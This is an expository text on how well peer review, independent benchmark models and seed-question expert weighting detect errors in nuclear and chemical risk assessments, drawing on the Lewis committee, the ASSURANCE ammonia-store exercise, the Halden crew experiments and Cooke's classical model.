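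The plant's owner first compares its PRA with the standard. It then chooses the scope of the review and gives the reviewers its self-assessment, which helps them decide where to concentrate. For a full review, at least five specialists usually read documents in advance and then meet for about a week. Together they must have experience in everything they examine, and they must be independent of the original study and any later upgrade to it. This excludes the people who built the model but not their professional colleagues, who would be hard to replace because few other people could follow the analysis. Reviewers supply their résumés for the final report, but according to NRC working-group notes, questions about their qualifications have occasionally arisen after a review was complete.

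The team looks broadly at the whole PRA and more deeply wherever something seems wrong. It must see enough to agree on whether the PRA meets each requirement and at which capability category, but it does not have to check every part of the model against every requirement. Reviewers record a problem as a "finding" if the owner must deal with it for the PRA to be technically adequate, and as a "suggestion" if a change would merely improve the PRA. The owner hears the results each day and can comment on the report. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, summarised the peer review of a risk study of the Indian Point plant in the early 1980s, the review reports it used already reflected the owners' comments. Such comments can correct a reviewer's misunderstanding, but an outsider who sees only the revised report cannot tell what the owners persuaded the reviewers to drop.

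NRC guidance describes cases in which the owner of a model gave an incomplete account of a finding, dealt with only part of the problem or simply recorded disagreement. The NRC therefore accepted a new peer review as a way to close old findings. Under the present procedure, independent reviewers can confirm that a correction resolves a finding, and the owner then no longer has to explain that finding in each application. Gilbertson and colleagues report that the owner decides whether this is worth the cost. A large review happens once, unless the owner later changes the model or its methods substantially.

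Reviewers examine only a sample of a model, so they are more likely to catch an error that the analysts repeated than one they made once. Suppose a review team closely examines one fault tree in five, chosen at random. It will miss an error in a single tree 80% of the time. If the analysts made the same error in ten trees, the team will miss all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

Real reviewers concentrate on the parts of the model that contribute most to the total risk instead of choosing parts at random. This is sensible, but it makes them more likely to catch errors that exaggerate a risk than errors that hide one. In the invented plant that loses its outside electricity, the steam pump fails 1 time in 50. If an analyst wrote 1 in 5,000 by mistake, the estimated frequency of fuel damage would fall from once in 100,000 reactor-years to once in 10 million, and a reviewer might skip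 that accident as too minor to examine.

### How many errors do reviewers find?

When the NRC sought views on a draft of the PRA standard, its staff asked where the requirements for reviewers and their process were too weak to give high confidence that a review would find deficiencies that significantly affect the results. One can answer indirectly by checking the reviewers' credentials and the time they have, as the industry guidance does. A direct answer would need a detection rate, the share of a model's errors that a review finds.

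The Lewis committee's work does not show what share of errors peer review catches, because nobody knows how many errors the Reactor Safety Study contained. Most of the evidence that peer review works on risk models likewise includes errors that reviewers found but no count of those they missed. The 1980s Finnish comparison of hazard-finding methods with real incidents found that the methods would have missed nearly half of the causes, but it tested the methods and not people reviewing a finished model.

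Rae and colleagues describe telling a good risk assessment from a bad one as "a black art", and have tried to make it more systematic. They catalogued flaws from published criticism and from peer reviews of real assessments, and grouped the flaws into levels of maturity. An assessment reaches a level only if its process and its report are free of all the flaws assigned to the levels below. An assessment with a basic mistake therefore stays at a low level, however sophisticated its statistics. Organisations can use the levels to decide which flaws to remove first, and reviewers can work from a common list.

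To test the catalogue, Rae and colleagues looked for its flaws in a set of real peer reviews and in their own industrial experience. This is good evidence that the flaws occur in practice and that competent people can spot them, but it does not show how often reviewers overlook them. The catalogue could include a flaw that reviewers regularly miss if a critic had described it elsewhere, but it could not include one that nobody in the field has noticed.

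Organisers could measure a review team's detection rate by planting errors in a PRA and counting how many the team finds. They could also give the same PRA to two teams and estimate the total number of errors from the overlap between their lists, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the errors, there are 50 in total. Together the teams found 38, so about 12 remain.

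The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. If the model contained another 25 errors that neither team would recognise, because both learned from the same textbooks, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 50.

The Reactor Safety Study had two major reviews, one by the Lewis committee and one by the power industry's EPRI. Science Applications, Inc., in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, found that they generally agreed on the issues, with two exceptions. One was the failure of a reactor to shut down when it should, the subject of the control-rod calculation, and the other was whether the study's numbers erred on the side of caution. The Lewis committee had said that it could not tell, but Science Applications argued that the average risk was most likely 12 times too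 high and at worst less than 4 times too low, and that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Two sets of experts therefore agreed that the study was overconfident but not on whether it overstated the risk. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a director at EPRI sat on the Lewis committee.

### Would tougher review do better?

Peer review can do better than a week with a cooperative owner. The Lewis committee, whose members included critics, spent a year on one study, heard testimony from industry and from other critics, and reported directly to the head of the NRC. Its report led the NRC to disavow a number it had promoted to the public three years earlier.

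The same study had already been peer reviewed. The authors circulated a draft in April 1974 and received more than 1,800 pages of comments, but Lewis and colleagues judged the process inadequate. Time was short, much of the country's expertise was in the reactor industry, where people had reasons to hold back, and the authors answered criticism defensively. One reviewer told the committee that his company had counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final report. This is a critic's own count, but if it is even roughly right, the early reviewers found many errors that the authors failed to correct. A tougher review therefore needs both more capable reviewers and someone with the authority to insist on corrections.

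Peer review also needs a model that outsiders can follow. When Lewis and colleagues reviewed the Reactor Safety Study, they struggled to trace a calculation from the main report through its eleven appendices, which had no index. They warned that this did not prove the analysis wrong, but it meant other experts could not confirm that it was right. Today's PRA standard has largely made numbers traceable, but reviewers still depend on the model's owner for documents, much as METR, a non-profit that reviews AI developers' risk reports, depends on the developers.

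The committee was also less adversarial than this comparison suggests, and it relied more on other people's work. The NRC's director of research helped Lewis draft its charter and choose its members, and one member took a senior post at the NRC a month before the committee reported. Many of the detailed critiques it used had appeared in the three years since the study was published, so earlier reviewers deserve part of the credit for its success. Most risk models never receive that much unpaid scrutiny.

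Even with more time and independence, the committee could not replace the factor of 5, settle the risk from earthquakes or say which accidents were missing, because the necessary data and research did not exist. Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that even a good review shows that work meets the normal standards of the field, not that the work is right.

The NRC took the same approach with NUREG-1150, which updated and extended the Reactor Safety Study. In June 1989 it formed a special committee of American and foreign experts to review the study, because it expected to rely on the results in its policy on severe accidents. An ordinary plant's PRA gets a week-long peer review instead.

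## What does agreement between independent models show?

Peer reviewers start from a finished model, so they may accept its builders' view of the plant without noticing. Teams in a benchmark exercise build their own models, so agreement between their results seems more reassuring. It should be less reassuring if the teams were likely to make the same mistakes.

### The Ispra exercises

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, organised four benchmark exercises on parts of a nuclear PRA. They covered the reliability of safety systems, common-cause failures, human error and the modelling of accident sequences (Poucet, 1991, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*).

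In the exercise on safety systems, each team gave an error range as well as an estimate. These ranges were much narrower than the spread of estimates across the teams, according to *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002). At least some of the teams were therefore overconfident, the same fault that the Lewis committee found in the Reactor Safety Study.

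In the exercise on common-cause failures, ten teams worked on the same set of problems about the backup system that feeds water to the steam generators at Grohnde, a German reactor. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* lists consensus procedures as one long-term aim of the series. Such procedures would make later analyses more consistent, but agreement between those analyses would then be less informative.

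The exercise on human error came closest to separating disagreement about a model's structure from disagreement about its data. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part, according to *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988). *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes one of the tasks, in which the teams estimated the errors that staff at a German plant would make during routine tests and maintenance. The teams made these estimates three times, with less freedom each time.

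In the first phase, each team used its own methods. The teams divided the work into different steps and concentrated on different parts of it, so the organisers could hardly compare the results. For the second phase, the organisers fixed the background assumptions and chose two errors for everyone to estimate, such as leaving vent valves open after a test. They also told the teams to use THERP, a handbook with tables of error probabilities for small actions, and SLIM, a method in which experts rate the conditions that affect performance and convert the ratings into a probability. Even with these shared assumptions and methods, the teams' estimates varied widely.

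In the third phase, the organisers supplied a complete model of a single error, a failure to notice that a valve had not closed, and the teams only had to put numbers into it. The spread narrowed, but considerable differences remained because teams looked up the error in different THERP tables, or in different rows of the same table. Differences in model structure therefore explained part of the disagreement, and the choice of data explained much of the rest.

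THERP and SLIM did agree fairly well, but some teams had used THERP's figures to calibrate SLIM, which made their SLIM results partly dependent on THERP. Boring and colleagues also point out that nobody compared the estimates with how often staff really make these errors, so the exercise could measure reliability but not validity.

### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

The later ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001) applied the same idea to a chemical plant. Seven European teams assessed an ammonia store with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and connections for ships, trucks and a pipeline. They worked from the same documents and had the same chance to visit the site and question its staff. Six teams estimated the yearly frequency of 11 specified accidents. The seventh instead counted how many independent failures each accident would require.

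After the first round, Lauridsen and colleagues found that some of the differences came from misunderstandings about the question. For a leak from the main feed pipe, one team had considered 10 metres of pipe and another 1,000. Some teams had allowed for the hours when a pipe was empty and others had not. The organisers then set the length of every pipe at 10 metres and specified the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for seven of the accidents.

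| Accident | First round | After common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Main feed pipe leaks badly | 42 | 26 |
| Ship's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 248 | 248 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the spread fell to one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's loading arm, but in their own figures four of the 11 accidents still had a spread of more than a hundredfold. The spread grew for the truck's tank because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. The common assumptions worked well for pipes, where much of the disagreement had been about what to count, but did little to reduce the spread for loading arms and vehicle tanks.

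The estimates for the truck's loading arm show how a model's structure and its data interact. One team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure rates existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team's estimate, the spread would have been 40 instead of 14,000. The estimate may be exceptionally pessimistic, as Lauridsen and colleagues say, but it included causes for which nobody had data. Discarding it would have brought the other teams into agreement by ignoring those causes.

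The organisers could not cleanly measure how much of the disagreement came from the models' structure, because they would have had to give every model the same inputs, and the models took different ones. One model might use a failure rate for a valve that another model did not contain.

The teams' estimates of how far the gas could still kill after a pressurised tank ruptured also varied, from 570 to 3,800 metres, so a local planner's safety zone would have depended heavily on which team the planner hired. The teams disagreed about the rupture of the refrigerated tank mainly because they defined it differently. Some assumed that the tank would vanish and release everything at once, others that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one that 40% of the roof would fail. The teams agreed much more closely on how fast ammonia would flow out of a short broken pipe, for which they all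 used the same equation. Experiments had tested that equation long before, so the agreement reflected real knowledge.

The teams also largely agreed on which accidents were more likely than others. In the first round, all six teams that estimated frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. This agreement supports using such models to set priorities, though the rankings were not entirely stable. In the second round, the team that raised its estimate moved this accident from the bottom of its list to fourth place.

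### Predictions tested on real crews

Neither the Ispra exercises nor ASSURANCE had outcomes to compare the estimates with. A later study of human error did, and *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* identifies this as the most notable difference from earlier benchmarks. The outcomes came from experiments in a full-scale control room simulator at Halden, Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) summarises the results (HRA stands for human reliability analysis).

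Fourteen licensed crews from a working plant faced simulated emergencies, and each emergency had an ordinary and a harder version. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods to predict how likely the crews were to fail at each required action. The analysts did not know how the crews had performed, and the staff who assessed the crews did not know the predictions.

In one emergency, a tube broke inside a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. The crews did this in the ordinary version, but in the harder version, where the radiation indicators that normally reveal the leak had failed, seven of the fourteen crews did not. In the other emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to start direct cooling of the reactor before the generators boiled dry. In the harder version, two of the three level indicators gave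 false readings. Seven of the ten crews with usable results started too late.

Many methods underestimated the chance of failure on these hardest actions, even though they rated them as difficult. For the late start of cooling, most predicted a failure rate above 1 in 10, but the observed rate was 7 in 10, and the error was fairly systematic across methods. The crews had to keep interpreting the situation as they worked through the written emergency procedures, whereas the analysts had often assumed that the procedures would keep most crews on the same path and that diagnosis would therefore matter mainly at the start. Some crews saw the trend in the water levels but were too absorbed in restoring the supply to stop and think about it.

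The analysts also shared an error in the opposite direction. All seven crews that started cooling late still started before the core would have been damaged. Most analysts had assumed that a crew that failed once would probably fail again, and they used a standard rule from THERP to raise the probability of a second failure. They had not allowed enough for the new information the crew would receive as the emergency developed.

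The methods' predictions also differed from one another. Even after the organisers excluded the highest and lowest prediction for each action, the rest typically differed by a factor of 10 or more in the water-supply emergency and up to 100 in the tube rupture. No method was consistently high or low, so a regulator could not choose one as a safe upper bound. As a group, the methods ranked the four hardest tube-rupture actions in the right order, although individual methods often got the order wrong. This is some evidence that combining models helps.

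The study could test only high failure probabilities. If none of 14 crews fails at an action, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8. Nearly any prediction for an easy action was therefore consistent with the results. The study also could not reliably separate a method's faults from those of the team using it, because few methods were used by more than one team.

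Boring and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory experiment that produced a different pattern. Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated factory under 12 combinations of workload, information and pay. They made the error he was studying 2.9% of the time. SLIM predicted 3.7%, and THERP predicted 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on an adjustment. These overall figures were close, but the judges' ranking of the 12 conditions by difficulty correlated only 0.38 with the actual ranking. The judges were not experts, so the result may not apply to professional analysts. It does show that an overall prediction can be close even when the judges poorly understand what drives the error rate.

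### The regulator's own plant models

Benchmark exercises are occasional, but the NRC has a permanent second set of models. Idaho National Laboratory maintains these Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models of the operating US nuclear plants for the agency. NRC staff can use them to calculate the risk of an event or a faulty component without relying on the owner's PRA. When the two results differ enough to affect a decision, the staff and the owner have to find out why. For example, one model may credit a backup pump that the other leaves out, or assume that operators have more time.

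Comparing a SPAR model with the owner's PRA is a useful check on an owner who has an interest in a low number. It also gives analysts a reason to examine particular assumptions, whereas peer reviewers must choose what to sample. But the two models are only partly independent. The laboratory built the SPAR models with information from the plants, and its analysts compared them with the owners' PRAs and investigated the main differences. Owners often take generic failure rates from data that the NRC collects. Both sides use the same basic method and similar formulas for common-cause failures. If both models give 1 in 100,000, the owner has probably not made a mistake unique to its own PRA, but the agreement is much weaker evidence against a mistake common to the whole industry.

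### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Computer scientists have studied this problem in an experiment that counted shared errors directly. Some engineers had proposed making critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority result. If the versions failed independently, two would rarely fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they did fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

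Working separately from the same specification, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed about 1% of the time. If failures at these individual rates had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same test about 126 times. They actually did so 1,255 times, and in two of the tests eight versions failed together.

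On average, a majority vote among three versions still failed about 19 times less often than a single version, but with independent failures the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Critics fairly objected that students are not professional programmers, but the versions were reliable enough that carelessness alone is a poor explanation for the coincident failures. Some of these failures occurred because different programmers mishandled the same awkward geometric cases.

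Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained how this could happen a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Their explanation does not require the programmers to communicate or copy. Some inputs are simply harder than others, and they are hard for everyone. Let h be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a given input. The probability that one program fails is the average of h over all inputs. The probability that two separately written programs both fail is the average of h²:

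average of h² = (average of h)² + variance of h.

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if the models failed independently. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice joint failures are more common than they would be under independence.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that half of all teams' programs fail on each hard input while none fail on the rest. A randomly chosen program then fails on an average of 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. In fact, both fail on 1% × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, which is 100 times the rate expected under independence.

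Some cases are also harder than others for risk models. A pipe of known length is easy to model, while a crew that sees false readings is hard, and the Halden results fit this pattern. Keeping teams separate does not make the hard cases easier. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to teams that use different methods. If the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the teams can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. To make agreement informative, an organiser should therefore choose teams with different methods, data and training, not just keep similar teams apart.

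### How many models is a group of models worth?

If several models estimate the same quantity, their average should be more accurate than a typical single estimate. How much more accurate depends on r, the correlation between their errors. Suppose that each of n models has the same error variance σ², and that every pair has the same correlation. The variance of the average's error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

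An average of m fully independent models would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten models with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. For accident frequencies, analysts would normally apply the formula to the logarithms of the estimates, because the errors are multiplicative.

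Without outcome data, an observer can see how far the models differ from one another, but not how far they are from the truth. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the expected variance among the estimates is σ²(1 − r), so shared error makes the models look more accurate than they are. With ten models and r = 0.9, someone who assumed independence would calculate a margin of error for the average that was about a tenth of the correct size. Close agreement can mean that σ is small or that r is large, and an observer can't tell which from the estimates alone. The same ambiguity affected rival credit-rating models before the 2008 financial crisis, and it would affect any group of AI risk models built on the same assumptions.

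Two of the six teams in ASSURANCE gave exactly the same frequency for the failure of the ship's loading arm, 4.8 in 10,000 per year. Both had multiplied eight deliveries a year by a failure rate of 6 in 100,000 per delivery, presumably from the same source. The other four estimates ranged from far below this figure to more than ten times above it. The match therefore showed only that the two teams had used the same input. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because analysts have few sources to choose from. Pasman and Rogers explain that failure data are scarce and that companies are reluctant to share theirs because they fear publicity and legal consequences.

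Climate scientists have studied dependence between models more thoroughly, because they have many models and a long record of observations. Research centres run the same experiments on their own models, and reports often present the average and spread of the results. But the centres share code. Norway's NorESM, for example, reuses much of an American model. In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman grouped models by the similarity of their simulated temperature and rainfall. Models with common code or from the same centre tended to group together.

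Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, compared 24 models with observations of twentieth-century climate and estimated that they were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent models. In the formula above, an average correlation of less than 0.1 reduces 24 models to 8. Shared code was one reason, but models written separately also have similar resolution and leave out similar small-scale processes. For decades, many models have produced a second band of heavy rain south of the equator in the Pacific that is much weaker in reality. Without satellite and rain gauge measurements, the models' agreement could have been taken as evidence that the band is as strong as they simulate.

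Agreement between climate models still has some value, because the models also rest on well-tested physics and scientists can give less weight to near-copies. But scientists can measure the models' shared errors only because they have observations. Nuclear analysts can also measure shared errors in predictions of pump failures and, to some extent, of how crews perform in a simulator. They can't do this for core damage frequency, so nobody knows what r is for a set of PRAs.

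### What disagreement reveals

When two estimates of the same frequency disagree, the gap between them sets a minimum for the larger error, even if nobody knows the right answer. If they differ by a factor of 100, at least one is wrong by a factor of 10 or more. If the highest and lowest of several estimates differ by a factor of k, the larger error is at least √k. For the truck's loading arm in ASSURANCE, at least one competent team was wrong by a factor of more than 100, even after the teams adopted common assumptions. Agreement does not limit the error, because two identical estimates can both be wrong by any amount.

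Disagreement can also help analysts find the assumption that caused it. The ASSURANCE teams discovered that they meant different things by "catastrophic rupture" only because their distances did not match. A single team would have had no reason to question its definition, and a reviewer might have shared that definition. Once the teams found the ambiguity, they could remove it by agreeing on the question.

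Fixing the length of a pipe ensures that all teams answer the same question, so the smaller spread in their results is a real improvement. Organisers should be more careful about removing other differences between teams. Telling every team to use the same failure rate would reduce the spread just as effectively, but the rate would be as uncertain as before. The first-round results would then reflect the uncertainty better than the final ones, and a decision-maker should see both.

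## Does testing experts on seed questions make their risk estimates reliable?

Risk models often need numbers that nobody has data for, such as the ones an ASSURANCE team guessed for the truck's loading arm. On larger projects, analysts ask a panel of experts to estimate these numbers. The experts usually disagree, and the analysts have to decide how much to trust each one.

Seed questions, whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn, give analysts evidence of how well experts estimate. The best-known method using them is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology from the late 1980s. Nuclear analysts have used it to study how radioactive material spreads after an accident. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

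### How the classical model scores experts

For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. The three numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If she is well calibrated, then over many questions the true values will fall in these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

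The calibration score measures how well the actual answers fit those rates. Let N be the number of seeds, sᵢ the share of true answers in bin i and pᵢ the expected share. The analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the p-value of this test, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would fit the expected rates at least this badly by chance.

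Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. Two of the true answers fall below her ranges, two fall above them, and three fall in each middle bin. The formula gives 20 × (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln ⅔), or 6.2, and her calibration score is about 0.10. A second expert has five true answers in each middle bin and none outside his ranges. His result is 20 × ln(0.5/0.45), or 2.1, and his score is about 0.55. His ranges should miss about one true answer in ten, so they look slightly too wide, which lowers his score. The best possible score with ten seed questions is 0.83, for an expert with one true answer below her ranges, one above them and four in each middle bin.

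An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the classical model also has an information score. For each seed, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' numbers and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If bin i covers a share rᵢ of this interval, the expert's information on that seed is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ). This is zero if she spreads her probability evenly over the interval and grows as her range narrows. Her information score is the average over the seeds.

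Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. The table shows three invented experts, including A and B from above, who give the same middle number for every seed and differ only in the width of their ranges. The interval for each seed runs from 0 to 100.

| Expert | True answers in the four bins | Stated 90% range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
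|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 35 to 65 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 39% |
| B | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 20 to 80 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.125 | 60% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 40 to 60 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 1% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight, because six of the ten true answers fall outside them. Calibration usually determines the weights, because calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while information scores differ much less.

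The analyst also sets a cut-off and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below it. She combines the remaining experts' probability distributions in a weighted average, which can be scored on the seeds as if it were another expert. She chooses the cut-off that gives this average the highest score.

An expert who knew these rules might misstate her beliefs to get a higher weight. Cooke proved that an expert who answers very many seed questions maximises her expected weight by being honest. Critics, including the decision analyst Robert Clemen, have objected that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one that always rewards honesty, and that the weights depend heavily on which seeds the analyst chooses. Cooke's proof applies to the full weight and a large number of seeds, so it is less reassuring when there are only ten.

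Ten seed questions are also too few to tell experts apart precisely. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of missing at most one answer in ten, which would make her look well calibrated. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements, more than any panel has time to make.

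### How experts and weights performed in 45 studies

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, reviewed 45 panels that had answered seed questions for paying clients. The panels included 521 experts, 98 of them on nuclear questions, and covered subjects from crane accidents to SARS. The review compared the performance-weighted combination of the experts' estimates with their simple average and with the best single expert, scoring each by calibration multiplied by information. The performance-weighted combination beat both in 27 panels. In another 15, the best expert received all the weight, so the combination was identical to that expert's estimates. The simple average came first in only one panel.

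A panel's credentials are weak evidence that its stated ranges are wide enough, which is a good reason to test experts. In 12 of the 45 panels in the database, even the best expert had a calibration score of 0.05 or less. Colson and Cooke reported in *Expert Elicitation* (2018) that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate.

Averaging the experts does not always solve this problem. The European Union and the NRC ran a study of the consequences of reactor accidents, with separate panels for different physical processes. The simple average had a calibration score of 0.001 on the panel for how radioactive material settles out of the air without rain or snow, while the performance-weighted combination scored 0.52. The organisers still used equal weights, because they had chosen the panels to represent different groups equally.

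Performance weighting did not help the panel on how radioactive material moves through soil. All four experts did badly on its 31 seed questions, and every combination of their estimates had a calibration score of 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens reanalysed the data, found no satisfactory explanation and attributed the result to a small panel and bad luck. The seed questions did at least reveal the problem, which a simple average of the estimates, without seed questions, would have hidden.

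### Do the weights work on fresh questions?

Most of these comparisons are biased toward performance weighting because the analysts used the same seeds to set the weights and to judge the result. Clemen raised this objection in 2008 and tried a fairer test. He removed one seed, set the weights with the rest, used them to predict the missing answer, and repeated this for every seed. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies Clemen examined, which could easily be chance.

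Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting, and gave a coin example. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another puts it at 20%. After five heads and five tails they deserve equal weight, and their average is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the weighted average gives tails a chance of only 32%. If she removes a head instead, heads gets only 32%. Performance weighting therefore predicts every removed toss badly, even though it gives the right answer with all the data. The bias is real, but the example also illustrates Clemen's worry that a single seed can change the weights a great deal.

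Later researchers divided the seeds into larger groups, using one group to set the weights and the other to test them. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible division in 62 studies and found that performance weights did significantly better. The true answer was closer to the middle estimate of the performance-weighted combination in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions reuse the same 62 studies many times and are far from independent, so the evidence is weaker than their number suggests.

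Colson and Cooke applied this method to 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. When they set and tested the weights on the same seed questions, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 studies. When they set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, it did so in 26. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 times.

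Performance weighting scored higher overall because it gave narrower ranges, though those ranges were somewhat less trustworthy. On the test seeds, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the simple averages, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss of calibration small, since calibration often varies by several orders of magnitude among the experts on one panel. That is a fair defence for most purposes. A nuclear regulator might still prefer the simple average, because the Lewis committee's main complaint about the Reactor Safety Study was that its stated uncertainty was too small.

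The advantage of performance weighting also varies between studies. In one of the 33, it did worse than equal weighting at every division of the seeds, although it had looked better when all the seeds were used both to set the weights and to test them. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators. Lin and Cheng, who are outside that group, removed one seed at a time and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from the published ones, so the software Lin and Cheng used may partly explain their result.

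### Seeds that share a cause

The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent, but organisers often choose similar ones. Suppose eight of the questions are about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each for a different region. If violence rose around the world that year, most of the answers may lie above an expert's ranges. She may then look badly calibrated only because she did not expect the global rise.

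Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated well-calibrated experts to see how often they would receive low calibration scores. About 5% of them should score below 0.05. When the seeds were strongly dependent, 14% did with ten seeds and 68% with 100. More seeds made the problem worse because the method counted each one as new evidence. Correlation limits how much information extra seeds can add, much as it does for extra models. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seeds is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

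In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. These estimates depend on how the analyst describes the similarity between questions. Correcting for dependence changed some weights but did not make the panels look well calibrated. In the study of political violence, all 15 experts who answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001 before the correction and still looked poorly calibrated after it.

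Calleo also examined 45 published studies but did not estimate how dependent their seed questions were on one another. If each study's seed questions provided only as much information as half that number of independent questions, the share of experts with a calibration score below 0.05 would fall from 75% to 53%. In 44% of the studies, more than 5% of the total weight would move between experts, but the top expert would change in only 9%.

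A better calibration score does not necessarily produce a better combined estimate. In Calleo's simulations, correcting for dependence did not improve predictions on new questions and sometimes made them slightly worse, because the uncorrected method mostly penalised experts who deserved it. The cut-off mattered more. Performance weighting clearly beat equal weighting on new questions without an optimised cut-off, but optimising the cut-off, which is the usual practice, gave almost all the weight to one or two experts and mostly removed the advantage.

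Dependence between seed questions also casts doubt on tests that use some seeds to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them. If violence was unusually high everywhere in 2016, an expert who happened to expect high numbers will do well on both sets. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds together when dividing them. Until someone reanalyzes the 33 studies that way, it is unclear how much of the 26-to-7 result comes from this kind of luck.

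### Methods without performance weights

The largest nuclear studies have mostly relied on preparing experts and having them discuss the evidence, instead of scoring their accuracy. For NUREG-1150, which updated the Reactor Safety Study, the organisers convened panels on questions that mattered to the result and that data could not settle, such as how much pressure a containment building could withstand. They trained the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities and gave them time to study the evidence and present it to one another. Interviewers then questioned each expert separately, and analysts averaged the answers with equal weights, without testing whose probabilities deserved more trust. The experts also had to document their reasoning, so a reviewer could see why they disagreed.

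Earthquake specialists use a process named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published it in 1997. Two large studies of earthquake hazard in the eastern United States had produced very different results, partly because they had used experts differently. In the more elaborate versions of the SSHAC process, specialists argue for rival models at workshops while others evaluate those models, and a review panel observes from the start. The process aims to produce a distribution that represents the range of views an informed technical community would find defensible.

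Cooke and Goossens call this aim a census. They quote the committee's guidance that an outlier on a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, if that better represents the wider community. This prevents one expert with unusual views from dominating the result. But if most of the community is wrong, the result will repeat the mistake, and an expert who noticed it will get little weight.

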